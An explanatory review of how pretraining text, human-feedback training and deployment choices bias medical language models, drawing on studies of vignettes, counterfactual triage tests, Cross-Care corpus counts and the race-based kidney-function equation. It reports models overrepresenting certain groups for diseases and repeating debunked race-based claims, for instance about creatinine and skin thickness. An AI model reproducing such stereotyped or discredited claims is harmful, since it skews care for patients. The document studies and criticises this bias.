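# How clinical data, human feedback and design choices introduce bias into medical language models

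## How a medical language model is made and how bias is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Doctors, hospitals, insurers and patients use such models to suggest diagnoses and treatments, answer questions about symptoms, and write and summarise medical records. Some of these models are general products, such as ChatGPT, and others were trained specially on medical text. Bias in a medical language model means a systematic tendency in its answers that the clinical facts do not justify. This tendency may disadvantage a group of patients. For example, a model might recommend weaker pain relief for a Black patient than for a White patient with the same injury. Bias may also favour a kind of answer, such as agreement with what the user already believes.

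Research on the subject is recent. *Bias in Large AI Models for Medicine and Healthcare* (2025), a survey, counts 55 studies up to June 2025, compared with 15 in 2023. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that US health systems are adopting AI faster than they build the governance needed to detect unequal care, while the federal government narrows its requirements. There is more evidence on bias against Black patients than against any other group.

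A model can pick up a bias from the text it learned from, the people whose judgments shaped its later training, or the decisions its developers made. A biased answer looks much the same regardless of its source.

### From raw text to an answer

A developer starts by choosing a corpus, the body of text the model will learn from. For a general model, the corpus includes a large share of the public web, plus books, computer code and scientific papers. Its medical text ranges from current guidelines to old textbooks and patients' forums. The developer's engineers decide what to keep, throw out and repeat, and they rarely publish the full list. The model learns little about patients who seldom appear in the text. Most models learn mainly from English in a standard written style, so they may misread a patient who writes in dialect or in another language.

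A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works with. A common English word is usually one token. The tokenizer splits a rare drug name, or a word from a language the corpus barely covers, into several tokens, and the model has to learn its meaning from those pieces. The developer fixes the vocabulary, the set of possible tokens, before training begins.

The architecture is the layout of the network. Almost every current language model is a Transformer, which computes a representation of each token from the other tokens around it, so "cold" is represented differently next to "cough" than next to "weather". The developer still has to choose the network's size and how much text it can process at once. It is less obvious how these choices could introduce bias. A small network may have less capacity to learn exceptions and so rely on the most frequent associations,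 or the architecture may hardly matter and nearly all the bias may come from the data. Only experiments can show which explanation is right.

The developer then runs pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of learning. At each position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. (Some models, such as Google's BERT, are instead trained to fill in words hidden in the middle of a sentence, on the same principle.) The formula has no term for truth or fairness. It favours a model that matches frequencies in the text, which can differ from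 frequencies among patients. If nine in ten passages about heart attacks describe a man, a model that gives a man a probability of 0.9 will score better than one that matches the real proportion among patients. This stage produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions.

Engineers also affect bias when they compare several versions of the model and choose which to keep. If they choose the one with the best average performance, it may do well on most patients but badly on a minority, and the average won't show the gap.

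Some developers continue training on medical text. BioBERT, an early example, was BERT trained further on biomedical literature, and ClinicalBERT was trained on clinical notes. Microsoft's BioGPT was trained on 15 million research abstracts. Whoever holds the data, often a research group or a hospital, chooses the material. Journal articles contain the medical profession's outdated beliefs as well as its current ones. A model trained to continue patient records learns both what clinicians did and how they described their patients.

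Post-training is all training after pretraining. Usually the developer first has people write good answers to sample questions and trains the model to imitate them. Raters then read two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these preferences to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer as an estimate of human approval, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. This last procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer picks the raters and writes their guidelines. *Bias in Large AI Models for Medicine and Healthcare* warns that the model may come to favour majority viewpoints if neither the raters nor the guidelines reflect a range of clinical expertise and cultural backgrounds. Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them.

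Whoever deploys the model makes the last decisions. A hospital or its software vendor writes standing instructions ("you are assisting a triage nurse"), decides whether the model should reason at length before it answers, and sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Someone also chooses the numeric precision, which is how coarsely the computer rounds the model's parameters to save memory. One model at one set of settings is called a configuration, and two configurations of the same model may show different biases. Bias can also arise when a model doesn't suit the place where it is used. For example, a model that learned from urban hospitals may serve rural patients badly. Runquist therefore addresses the leaders of health systems, who decide which tools to buy, deploy and monitor.

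### What counts as bias

Researchers use the word "bias" in different ways. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Rao, Boutrous and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean systematic differences in a model's performance or outputs between groups of patients. These differences are easy to measure, but some are clinically justified. Sickle cell disease, for example, is far more common in people of African descent than in people of northern European descent, so a model is right to rate the disease as more likely in a Black patient. The definition at the start of this section therefore has a clause about clinical facts.

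A model's risk estimates for two groups should differ only as much as the evidence justifies. Suppose a disease affects 3% of one group and 1% of another among patients who come in with a certain complaint. Before any tests, a model is correct to put the risk three times as high in the first group, but putting it ten times as high exaggerates a real difference into a stereotype. If a patient then has a positive blood test that multiplies the odds of disease by 1,000, the probability rises to about 97% for someone in the first group and 91% for someone in the second. Group membership now makes little difference to the probability, so a model that still treats the two patients very differently is biased, even though it began from accurate statistics.

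Developers cannot remove bias by deleting race and sex from the record. Both can carry clinical information, and leaving them out may make a model less accurate for the patients the deletion was meant to protect. Runquist therefore offers health systems criteria for when to keep race or ancestry as a variable.

Bias also differs from error. A model that misses one in ten heart attacks, regardless of who the patient is, is inaccurate but not biased. Hallucination, the invention of false or unsupported statements, is also an error rather than a bias, unless the invented statements are skewed in some direction.

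Within bias against groups there are three things to keep apart, and Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, a systematic review of 38 studies, provide examples of each:

- Unequal treatment, which the review calls allocative harm. In a test with 200 prompts about suspected heart attacks, GPT-3.5 gave different advice on diagnosis and management when the prompt specified a patient's race or gender.
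- Stereotyped portrayal, or representational harm. The image generator DALL-E 3, when asked for pictures of individual Australian paramedics, drew only light-skinned men.
- Unequal accuracy, or performance disparity. ChatGPT answered 81.25% of questions from the Chinese medical licensing examination correctly in Chinese and 86.25% in English translation.

None of these implies the others. A model that writes stereotyped stories about patients may still triage patients evenly. A model can also be equally accurate for men and women and still treat them unequally, if its mistakes with men are mostly needless tests and its mistakes with women are mostly missed diagnoses.

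Deciding whether a difference is justified takes medical judgment, and reviewers can get it wrong. Suenghataiphorn and colleagues list under allocative harm a study that found ChatGPT recommended urgent care more often to 75-year-olds than to 25-year-olds with the same symptoms, but for many symptoms a good doctor would do the same.

### The counterfactual test and the noise floor

The counterfactual test is the standard way to look for unequal treatment. A researcher gives the model the same case twice, changes one detail such as the patient's race, and compares the answers. Since the prompts are otherwise identical, any consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail.

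A difference between a model's answers counts as bias only if it is consistent. A language model produces a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The noise floor is the rate at which answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

A model can give different answers to the same question, so counting the answers that change when a patient's race is changed is not enough to measure racial bias. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether each of 100 emergency patients needs a scan, then changes "White" to "Black" throughout and asks again, and 10 answers change. If 10 answers also change when the researcher reruns the original cases unchanged, the result of the swap is not evidence that race affected the answers.

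The direction of the changes can still help distinguish bias from random variation. When the two prompts are identical, a change from "scan" to "no scan" is as likely as the reverse, so ten changes should split roughly evenly. If all ten Black patients lost their scan, random variation would be an unlikely explanation, because ten changes all go the same way by chance only about once in 500 times. A careful study therefore repeats every prompt several times and reports both the net shift between groups and the number of answers that changed.

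SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which three researchers built 20 teams of language models that confer before settling on a triage decision. They gave each team a 47-year-old man with chest pain, once with no mention of race and once with the word "Black" added. Over 60 runs, the teams rated the Black patient as more urgent 57 times and showed no difference three times, a result too consistent to be noise. Some of the shift could come from naming any race at all. Comparing "Black" with "White" removes that doubt, and the researchers' larger set of 120 real emergency visits included both versions. Bias also need not mean worse care for the patient described. Rating one patient as more urgent than warranted is still bias, and in a full emergency department it makes someone else wait longer.

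The test detects only how the model responds to the detail that was changed. In real records, race is also correlated with insurance, address, past treatment and the wording of the notes, so a model can treat groups unequally through any of these even if the word "Black" has no effect on its output.

### A hospital algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known example of that blind spot is a commercial algorithm that was not a language model. US health systems used it to find patients for care management, programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. It gave each patient a risk score. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and those above the 55th got a referral. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so swapping a patient's race would not have changed the score.

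In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared an algorithm's risk scores with patients' actual health. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses.

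The cause was the quantity that the algorithm predicted. Its developers wanted to find people with high future health needs, but no dataset has a variable for that, as Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*. So they predicted future costs instead. Sickness does raise costs, but because of discrimination and barriers to access, health systems spend less on Black patients than on White patients with the same conditions. The algorithm predicted these lower costs accurately and ranked Black patients lower as a result. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates (of patients given a 20% risk, 20% should have the condition). The algorithm was well calibrated for cost but poorly calibrated for illness.

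Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that removing the disparity would raise the share to 46.5%. The second figure describes what selection would look like if it followed sickness, though people often quote it as the result of a repaired algorithm. In a separate exercise, which the trade publication HealthExec describes, the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, and this reduced the bias by 84%. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, the original had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients; an 84% cut leaves about 8,000.

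The industry as a whole did not adopt the repair. In his 2024 testimony, Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". In a June 2026 KFF podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, he again discussed how far health care has come since the study.

### Testing a source and guessing at one

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its source because they had access to how the algorithm was built as well as to its output. When they changed the prediction target, most of the bias went away. Very few researchers studying medical language models have had that kind of access.

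In their review, Suenghataiphorn and colleagues searched three medical databases up to January 2025, kept 38 studies out of 1,065 records, and sorted the studies by source of bias. Data-related bias comes from training data that misrepresent patients or preserve past inequities, and model-related bias comes from the design, training and evaluation of the model. No study had examined the third category, deployment bias. By a count of the review's table, 12 studies fall under data-related bias and 22 under model-related bias, while four found no bias.

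The review classifies bias as model-related about twice as often as data-related, but these categories don't establish what caused it. In one study classified as data-related, ChatGPT simplified 750 radiology reports labelled with the patient's race, and the reading level of the output differed between groups. In another, classified as model-related, ChatGPT wrote 1,400 recommendation letters for people with male and female names, and the language differed between the two. Both studies compared a finished commercial product's responses to prompts, so neither could show whether the difference began in the corpus, the architecture or the raters' preferences.

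Comparing two models does not identify the source of a bias either. The review's main illustration of model-related bias is a study in which Google's Gemini recommended strong opioids more readily than GPT-4 for the same 40 patients. The patients' race and sex made no difference to either model's recommendations. But Gemini and GPT-4 come from different companies and differ in corpus, architecture and post-training, so the comparison shows that some decision by a developer matters, but not which one.

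Of the 38 studies, one changed a stage of training. It tested several language models on 200 clinical notes from a medical centre in South Asia, then trained them further on local records. The models did poorly before the local training and better after it, which is good evidence that the choice of records affects accuracy in a new place. The study did not compare groups of patients within the hospital, so it provides little evidence about bias by race or sex. The other 37 studies tested finished models, so the source of any bias they found is an inference. Eleven of the 38 examined image generators, mostly by asking for pictures of doctors, which is a different task from advising on treatment.

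To attribute a bias to one stage, a researcher has to vary that stage and hold the others fixed. Researchers can test the effect of the corpus by training the same architecture on two different bodies of text, and the effect of the architecture by training different networks on the same text. Both tests require pretraining from scratch, which only a few companies can afford at full scale, so researchers work with small models or look for indirect evidence, such as how often a corpus mentions a disease together with a particular group. They can test the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with the version that users get, and the effect of settings by running a single model in several configurations. These two tests are fairly cheap when the developer has released the model's parameters.

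Obermeyer told the Senate committee that buyers and regulators do not need to know why an algorithm is biased; they can check whether its predictions are accurate and equitable, and refuse to pay if they are not. That seems right for a hospital choosing between products. It is less useful to developers building the next one, because these checks don't identify the cause of the bias. If the bias came from the human raters, a developer who blames the training text will waste money cleaning it.

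Even in a clean experiment, the finding depends on the conditions that were held fixed. A model may learn an association from its training corpus, post-training may hide it, and a change of instructions may bring it out again. Changing the corpus, the post-training or the instructions would then change the result, so each could fairly count as a source of the bias.

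## Links between diseases and patient groups in pretraining text

If a corpus mentions a disease mostly near words for one group of patients, a model trained on it may link the two, regardless of which patients actually have the disease. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea. They used The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text, because anyone can search it and two families of models were trained only on it.

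### Three rankings for each disease

For the first ranking, two physicians listed terms for 89 diseases, six racial and ethnic groups and three gender groups (male, female and non-binary). Chen and colleagues then counted how often a disease term appeared near a group term in The Pile. They tried windows of 50, 100 and 250 tokens, which run from about a sentence or two to a long paragraph. The top group for each disease was the same in all three, so they reported results from the widest. Diabetes, for example, appeared near terms for White people 129,358 times, Black people 73,293 times, Asian people 28,723 times, Hispanic people 24,370 times and Indigenous people 13,062 times.

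Chen and colleagues based the second ranking on the model's logits, the raw scores it computes before turning them into probabilities. They wrote ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America", and filled them in with every combination of disease and group. They then averaged the logits over the ten templates and ranked the groups from highest average to lowest. The model did not write an answer, so refusals and hedging could not affect the ranking.

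The third ranking was based on real US prevalence. The team looked for figures on all 89 diseases, but the sources differed too much in date and method, so it used only 15 diseases, with official statistics from the National Health Interview Survey. For diabetes, the age-adjusted rates per 10,000 people were 2,350 for Indigenous, 1,320 for Hispanic, 1,310 for Black, 1,140 for Asian and 860 for White Americans.

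To compare two rankings, Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of groups and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs)

With *n* groups there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Identical rankings give a tau of 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average around 0. Suppose the text ranks four groups in the order P, Q, R, S and a model ranks them Q, P, S, R. The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two (P and Q, R and S), so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

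In the diabetes figures above, the Pile's ranking of the five groups is nearly the reverse of the survey's. The two rankings agree on only one of the ten pairs (Black above Asian), so tau is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8.

### How closely the models followed the text

Pythia and Mamba are the two families of open models trained only on The Pile. Pythia is a Transformer, while Mamba has a different architecture that reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. Neither family's rankings matched real prevalence, with tau close to zero at every model size for both race and gender.

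The models usually matched the text better than they matched reality, especially on gender, but their match with the text wasn't close. White was the most frequent racial group in the text for 87 of the 89 diseases. The models ranked either White or Black first for most diseases, and Chen and colleagues describe the agreement with the text on the top group as generally poor. Pacific Islanders came last in both the text and the models' rankings. Indigenous people were second to last in the text for 86 of the 89 diseases, whereas the models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost all of them.

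Two further results suggest that models do not simply reproduce how often diseases and patient groups appear together in the text. Larger models followed the text's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones. The match was also no better for diseases that The Pile mentions often than for those it mentions rarely. *Cross-Care* states in its introduction that differences in the corpus align with the models' scores regardless of size and architecture, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

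A serious weakness of the counts is that the program included "white" and "black" without checking that they referred to race, so a passage about white blood cells added to the total for White patients. Chen and colleagues tried software that could distinguish these uses, but it was too slow for a corpus of this size. "Hispanic" and "Asian" are much less ambiguous, so the error mainly inflates the counts for White and Black patients, which were also the highest. For perforated ulcers, The Pile had 108 mentions near "white" terms and 71 near "black" terms, compared with seven for Hispanic and four for Asian. Black stools are a well-known sign of a bleeding ulcer, so some of those 71 mentions may have nothing to do with Black patients. The program also ignored meaning, so a statement that a disease is rare in Asian women counted as a link between the disease and Asian women.

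The comparison with reality is also mismatched, because the text ranking uses the number of mentions while the survey ranking uses the rate within each group. White Americans have the lowest diabetes rate of the five groups, but they are so numerous that they make up the largest group of US diabetes patients. A corpus that mentioned every real patient exactly once would therefore rank White first and score badly against the survey. The template has the same problem, since "diabetes patients are usually White in America" is closer to the truth than the same sentence with "Indigenous".

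The gender comparison doesn't have this problem, because there are about as many women as men. The Pile mentions mental illness 514,463 times near male terms and 452,074 times near female terms, but the survey found 2,720 cases per 10,000 women and 1,810 per 10,000 men. COVID-19 appears 162,974 times near male terms and 97,676 times near female terms, though the real rates were almost equal. Some of the male terms probably refer to doctors or politicians rather than patients, but a model trained on this text still learns a distorted picture of who is ill.

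### What further training and a change of language altered

Chen and colleagues also tested widely used open models in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. The models included Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Mistral, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5. They were trained on other corpora, and many had gone through post-training. Tau against real prevalence ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05.

For all 15 diseases with survey data, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 ranked Asian people first, Hispanic people last, and women above men. In the survey, Asian Americans had the lowest rate for 11 of the 15. A ranking that hardly changes from one disease to the next cannot come from links between particular diseases and particular groups. More likely, the model assigns some group names a higher probability than others in that kind of sentence, whichever disease it mentions. Subtracting each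 group's average score over all diseases would remove this general difference and leave the specific links.

Post-training moved the rankings without making them more accurate. For the large Llama 2 model, Chen and colleagues compared several methods:

- Training on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (a method that trains on preference data without a separate reward model), left the order of racial groups nearly unchanged. Average tau between the base model's rankings and the later ones was at least 0.8.
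- RLHF, which produced the chat version, changed the order noticeably.
- Further pretraining on medical text, which produced a model called Meditron, also changed it noticeably.

In English, all of these methods shifted the model towards women over men and away from Black patients, and none brought it closer to real prevalence. Mistral's gender rankings changed most after RLHF and after further training on biomedical text. In the small Qwen1.5 model, preference training changed the favoured group from Asian to Indigenous. Post-training seems able to change which group a model favours without improving its knowledge of who gets the disease. Other experiments have found stereotyped associations that persist after safety training.

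Meditron's result is disappointing for anyone who hoped that medical text would correct the bias. But medical literature has its own conventions for describing patients, and case reports don't necessarily reflect how common a disease is in each group.

The models' answers also changed with the language of the question, although every template asked about patients in America. The Llama 2 and Mistral models favoured Black patients in English and Spanish and White patients in Chinese and French. They also favoured women in Chinese and men in French. Qwen1.5, which learned mostly from English and Chinese, favoured Asian patients in those two languages and Black patients in Spanish and French. Chen and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they suspect that the mix of pretraining text matters most, because post-training mostly changed answers in the language of its preference data.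 That pattern would fit a model that stores partly separate associations for each language, but the experiment can't confirm this.

### From scores to case descriptions

Few users see a model's logits, so a more realistic test is to ask the model to invent a patient, as a medical teacher might when preparing a class. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 for vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with 18 conditions. They wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times per condition, which produced 1,000 vignettes for each condition. They then compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures.

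The most extreme result was for sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflammatory cells form in the lungs and other organs. GPT-4 described a Black patient 966 times out of 1,000 and a Black woman 810 times. Black Americans and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but they make up a smaller share of real patients than of the patients GPT-4 described. The vignettes generally included too few Hispanic and Asian patients, except for hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they included too many. For conditions that affect men and women about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, GPT-4 described mostly men.

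When the prompt mentioned Canada or Norway, GPT-4 produced more White patients for most diseases, but sarcoidosis patients remained disproportionately Black and hepatitis B patients disproportionately Asian. Varying the randomness of the output made little difference.

The same associations appeared when GPT-4 made diagnoses. Zack and colleagues gave it 19 teaching cases, changing only the patient's race and gender, and its ranking of the correct diagnosis changed significantly in seven. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat, and the experts' top diagnosis was infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 put that first for every White patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest of these men it put gonorrhoea of the throat first. GPT-4 wasn't consistently better at finding the right disease in groups where the disease is more common, so prevalence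 doesn't seem to justify the shifts.

The problem persists in later models. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Sorich and colleagues (2026) repeated the vignette test on two models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They used the same 18 conditions, specified a US population, and collected 36,000 vignettes. For each condition, they subtracted each group's real share of patients from its share in the vignettes. Black patients were overrepresented by a median of 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4 in the earlier study. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. Women were underrepresented by a median of 27 points for o3-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-R1.

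The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier publication, so the comparison between generations is loose. Docking and colleagues argue that the comparison is conservative, because naming the United States in the prompt should have brought the new models closer to US figures. They also read the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 20 of its vignettes. When choosing a patient's race or gender, the model often used phrases such as "more prevalent in" but gave no percentages. This kind of reasoning may strengthen a stereotype, because the model first states which group has the higher risk and then picks a patient from that group, but 20 vignettes are too few to settle the matter.

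In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) explicitly told five models to follow real US racial distributions and avoid stereotypes, then collected 100 vignettes per model for each of ten conditions. All five models deviated significantly from these distributions on every condition. They measured the deviation with the chi-square statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. A model that drew patients at random from the true distribution over five groups would average about 4. GPT-4.1 came closest with a mean of 152, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest away with 211.

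In *Same child, different risk*, published in August 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues asked seven newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3, which of two ten-year-olds had a higher risk of obesity. The children differed in only one characteristic, such as race or family income. Most models chose the Black or Hispanic child over the White child in most versions of the question, and the models chose the child from a low-income family in 40 of 42 comparisons. Black and Hispanic children in the United States do have higher obesity rates, so choosing them matches the population pattern. But the prompts stated that all other conditions were equal, which removes much of the reason for the difference. The test also does not measure how large the models take the difference to be.

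### Exaggerated and invented differences

In its vignettes, GPT-4 greatly exaggerated a real difference between patient groups in sarcoidosis and produced a difference in heart failure, where there is hardly any. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that GPT-4 made 901 of 1,000 heart failure patients male, although about half of real patients are men. The study also found that GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of 15 cardiovascular conditions. GPT-4o, a later model, overrepresented men in 11 and women in the other four.

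A model can even reverse a real difference between patient groups. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, found that 79.2% of the patients with hypertension generated by Baidu's Ernie were male. In the Chinese national data, most people with hypertension are women.

The table compares some of these figures with the true shares. The true shares for sarcoidosis, hepatitis B, rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis are US estimates from *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), in which Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the same vignette prompts on a small open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct.

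| Condition | Group | Model | Share of generated patients | Share of real patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis | Black | GPT-4 | 97% | 37.6% |
| Sarcoidosis | Black | OLMo | 69% | 37.6% |
| Sarcoidosis | Female | GPT-4 | 84% | 64% |
| Hepatitis B | Asian | OLMo | 74% | 21.1% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | Female | GPT-4 | 97% | 66% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Female | GPT-4 | 96% | 76% |
| Heart failure | Male | GPT-4 | 90% | about 50% |
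| Hypertension | Male | GPT-4 | 88% | about 49% |
| Hypertension (China) | Male | Ernie | 79.2% | 42.4% |

An exaggerated link between a disease and a group is harder to notice than an invented one, because a doctor who checks it will find that the group does have a higher risk. The error can still be very large. GPT-4's sarcoidosis vignettes have about 28 Black patients for every patient who is not Black, while the ratio among real US patients is about 0.6 to one. Someone who treated the vignettes as statistics would overestimate Black Americans' relative risk about 47-fold, and might not consider sarcoidosis in a White man with a persistent cough.

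The two errors also need different corrections. If a difference is invented, the model should stop linking the disease to the group. If it is exaggerated, the model should weaken the link to match the real difference, because removing it would make the model underrate a real risk. Blunt corrections can fail. When Zack and colleagues added an instruction to avoid bias, GPT-4 made too many patients female and Black for every disease, whatever the real prevalence. Asking it to consider prevalence barely changed the results. A counterfactual test can't distinguish the two errors, because it shows that a model treats two groups differently but not how differently it should treat them.

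A model can produce a skewed set of vignettes even when it has learned the correct proportions, because it generates each patient without seeing the other 999 answers. Suppose it has learned correctly that 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis are women. If it always describes the most likely patient, all 1,000 of its patients will be women. *Coding Inequity*, the preprint of the study by Zack, Lehman and colleagues, lists the ten prompts, one of which explicitly requests "a typical patient". Docking and colleagues also raise the possibility that models produce prototypes instead of representative samples.

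This explanation is plausible for rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis, where most patients are women. It fits poorly for sarcoidosis, because most US patients aren't Black, and for Ernie's hypertension cases, because most real patients are women. For sarcoidosis, the model seems to generate the patient most distinctive of the disease, which is close to a stereotype. Either way, students who learn from hundreds of such cases get a narrow idea of who can have the disease.

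### Evidence about the cause

*Cross-Care* found a fairly weak correlation between the counts in one corpus and the scores of models trained on it. Chen and colleagues did not change the text and retrain a model, so they could not show that different counts would have produced different scores. Researchers can't check for this correlation in GPT-4 and o3-mini because OpenAI keeps its training text private. Zack and colleagues suggest both training data and RLHF as possible sources of bias, but their experiment could not separate the two.

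Ahsan and colleagues got closer to identifying a cause, though one inside the model rather than in its training text. They used a method called activation patching. First, they ran OLMo on the sentence "The patient is Male" and recorded the numbers that one layer computed for "Male". They then had the model write vignettes about multiple sclerosis and, at the end of the disease's name, replaced that layer's numbers with the recorded ones. When they doubled the strength of the replacement, every patient became male, and the rest of each vignette changed little. Numbers taken from the word "prostate" had the same effect, and also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other jobs that people associate with women.

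This is causal evidence that OLMo represents the patient's gender at the name of the disease, before it writes anything about the patient. The representation of race was more spread out across the network and harder to change. Because the experiment used a finished model, it cannot show where in training the association came from.

The results across languages and countries suggest, but don't prove, that the bias comes from the pretraining text. In the obesity test, models from Western companies tended to assign the higher risk to rural children and models from Chinese companies to urban children, although every prompt was in English. Differences in either the training text or the raters could explain this.

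In a study of gender bias outside medicine, Pythia's developers repeated the last part of pretraining with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender stereotyping on general tests. This makes it more plausible that disease associations also come from the corpus, but pronouns are far more frequent than disease names, and a similar change may not work for a disease such as sarcoidosis. A medical version of the test has to compare models trained on different corpora, as one team has done with nine models.

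## Discredited race-based medicine in the medical literature

A model can also learn a claim that doctors once accepted and have since dropped. When a medical society withdraws a formula, the papers, textbooks and web pages that recommended it stay in circulation, and the correction adds only one more document. Pretraining trains a model to predict all of this text, so the old version may remain the more probable answer for years. One example is a formula for kidney function that gave Black patients a different result from everyone else.

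### The race multiplier in kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid, in millilitres, that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, scaled to a standard body size. A healthy adult under 60 has a GFR above 90. Measuring GFR directly is laborious, so laboratories calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

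In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published the equation that became the most common in the United States. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from the US government's kidney institute, still gives it in full. For a patient whose creatinine is above a threshold κ (0.7 mg/dL for women, 0.9 for men), it reduces to:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/κ)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

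The equation's last term raises a Black patient's result by 15.9%. According to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*, the term was included because Black participants in earlier studies had higher average creatinine than other participants with the same measured GFR. The equation applied that average difference as a correction to every Black patient.

For a 55-year-old woman with a creatinine of 2.8 mg/dL, four times the threshold, the eGFR without the race multiplier is 141 × 0.187 × 0.680 × 1.018 = 18.3. If her record describes her as Black, it is 21.2.

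US patients start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis, and those who have waited longer generally get priority (Poff, 2022, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*). At 18.3 the woman could start accumulating time as soon as she joined the list, but at 21.2 she could not. With the multiplier, she reaches 20 only when her result without it would be 17.3. If her kidney function falls by two points a year, the multiplier delays the start of her waiting time by about 16 months. A doctor who sees the higher number may also refer her to a transplant centre later.

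In July 2020 two US kidney organisations set up a task force on the question. After ten months' work, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it recommended that all US laboratories switch immediately to a new CKD-EPI equation without race. NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults* gives the 2021 version, which for the same patient reduces to:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/κ)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

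Her result is now 19.3, whatever her race. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that deleting only the multiplier would have underestimated Black patients' kidney function by more than the new equation does, so the researchers changed the other numbers as well. On average, the new equation still gives results about 4% too low for Black patients and 4% too high for others. For decisions close to a cutoff, NIDDK recommends adding a second blood marker, cystatin C.

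The US transplant network banned race-based formulas in July 2022, and from January 2023 it made transplant programmes restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. By June 2025, programmes had credited 21,119 candidates with a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 104 of 274 eligible patients at one centre could not benefit because they lacked the necessary old laboratory records.

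### Answers from four chatbots in 2023

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested whether commercial models still repeated such ideas. Four physicians wrote nine questions about abandoned formulas and about false beliefs that an earlier survey had found among medical trainees. The team asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each question five times, clearing the conversation each time. Two physicians checked all 180 answers for debunked claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

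Every model produced some. The results differed a good deal by topic:

- **Kidney function.** Asked how to calculate eGFR, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended using race in some runs, even when the question did not mention it. Some answers justified this with the false assertion that Black people have different muscle mass and therefore higher creatinine.
- **Lung capacity.** The models brought in race only when the question specified a Black man or woman. One GPT-4 answer put normal values for Black people 10–15% lower than for White people of the same age and size.
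- **Skin thickness.** All four models described differences between Black and White skin that do not exist.
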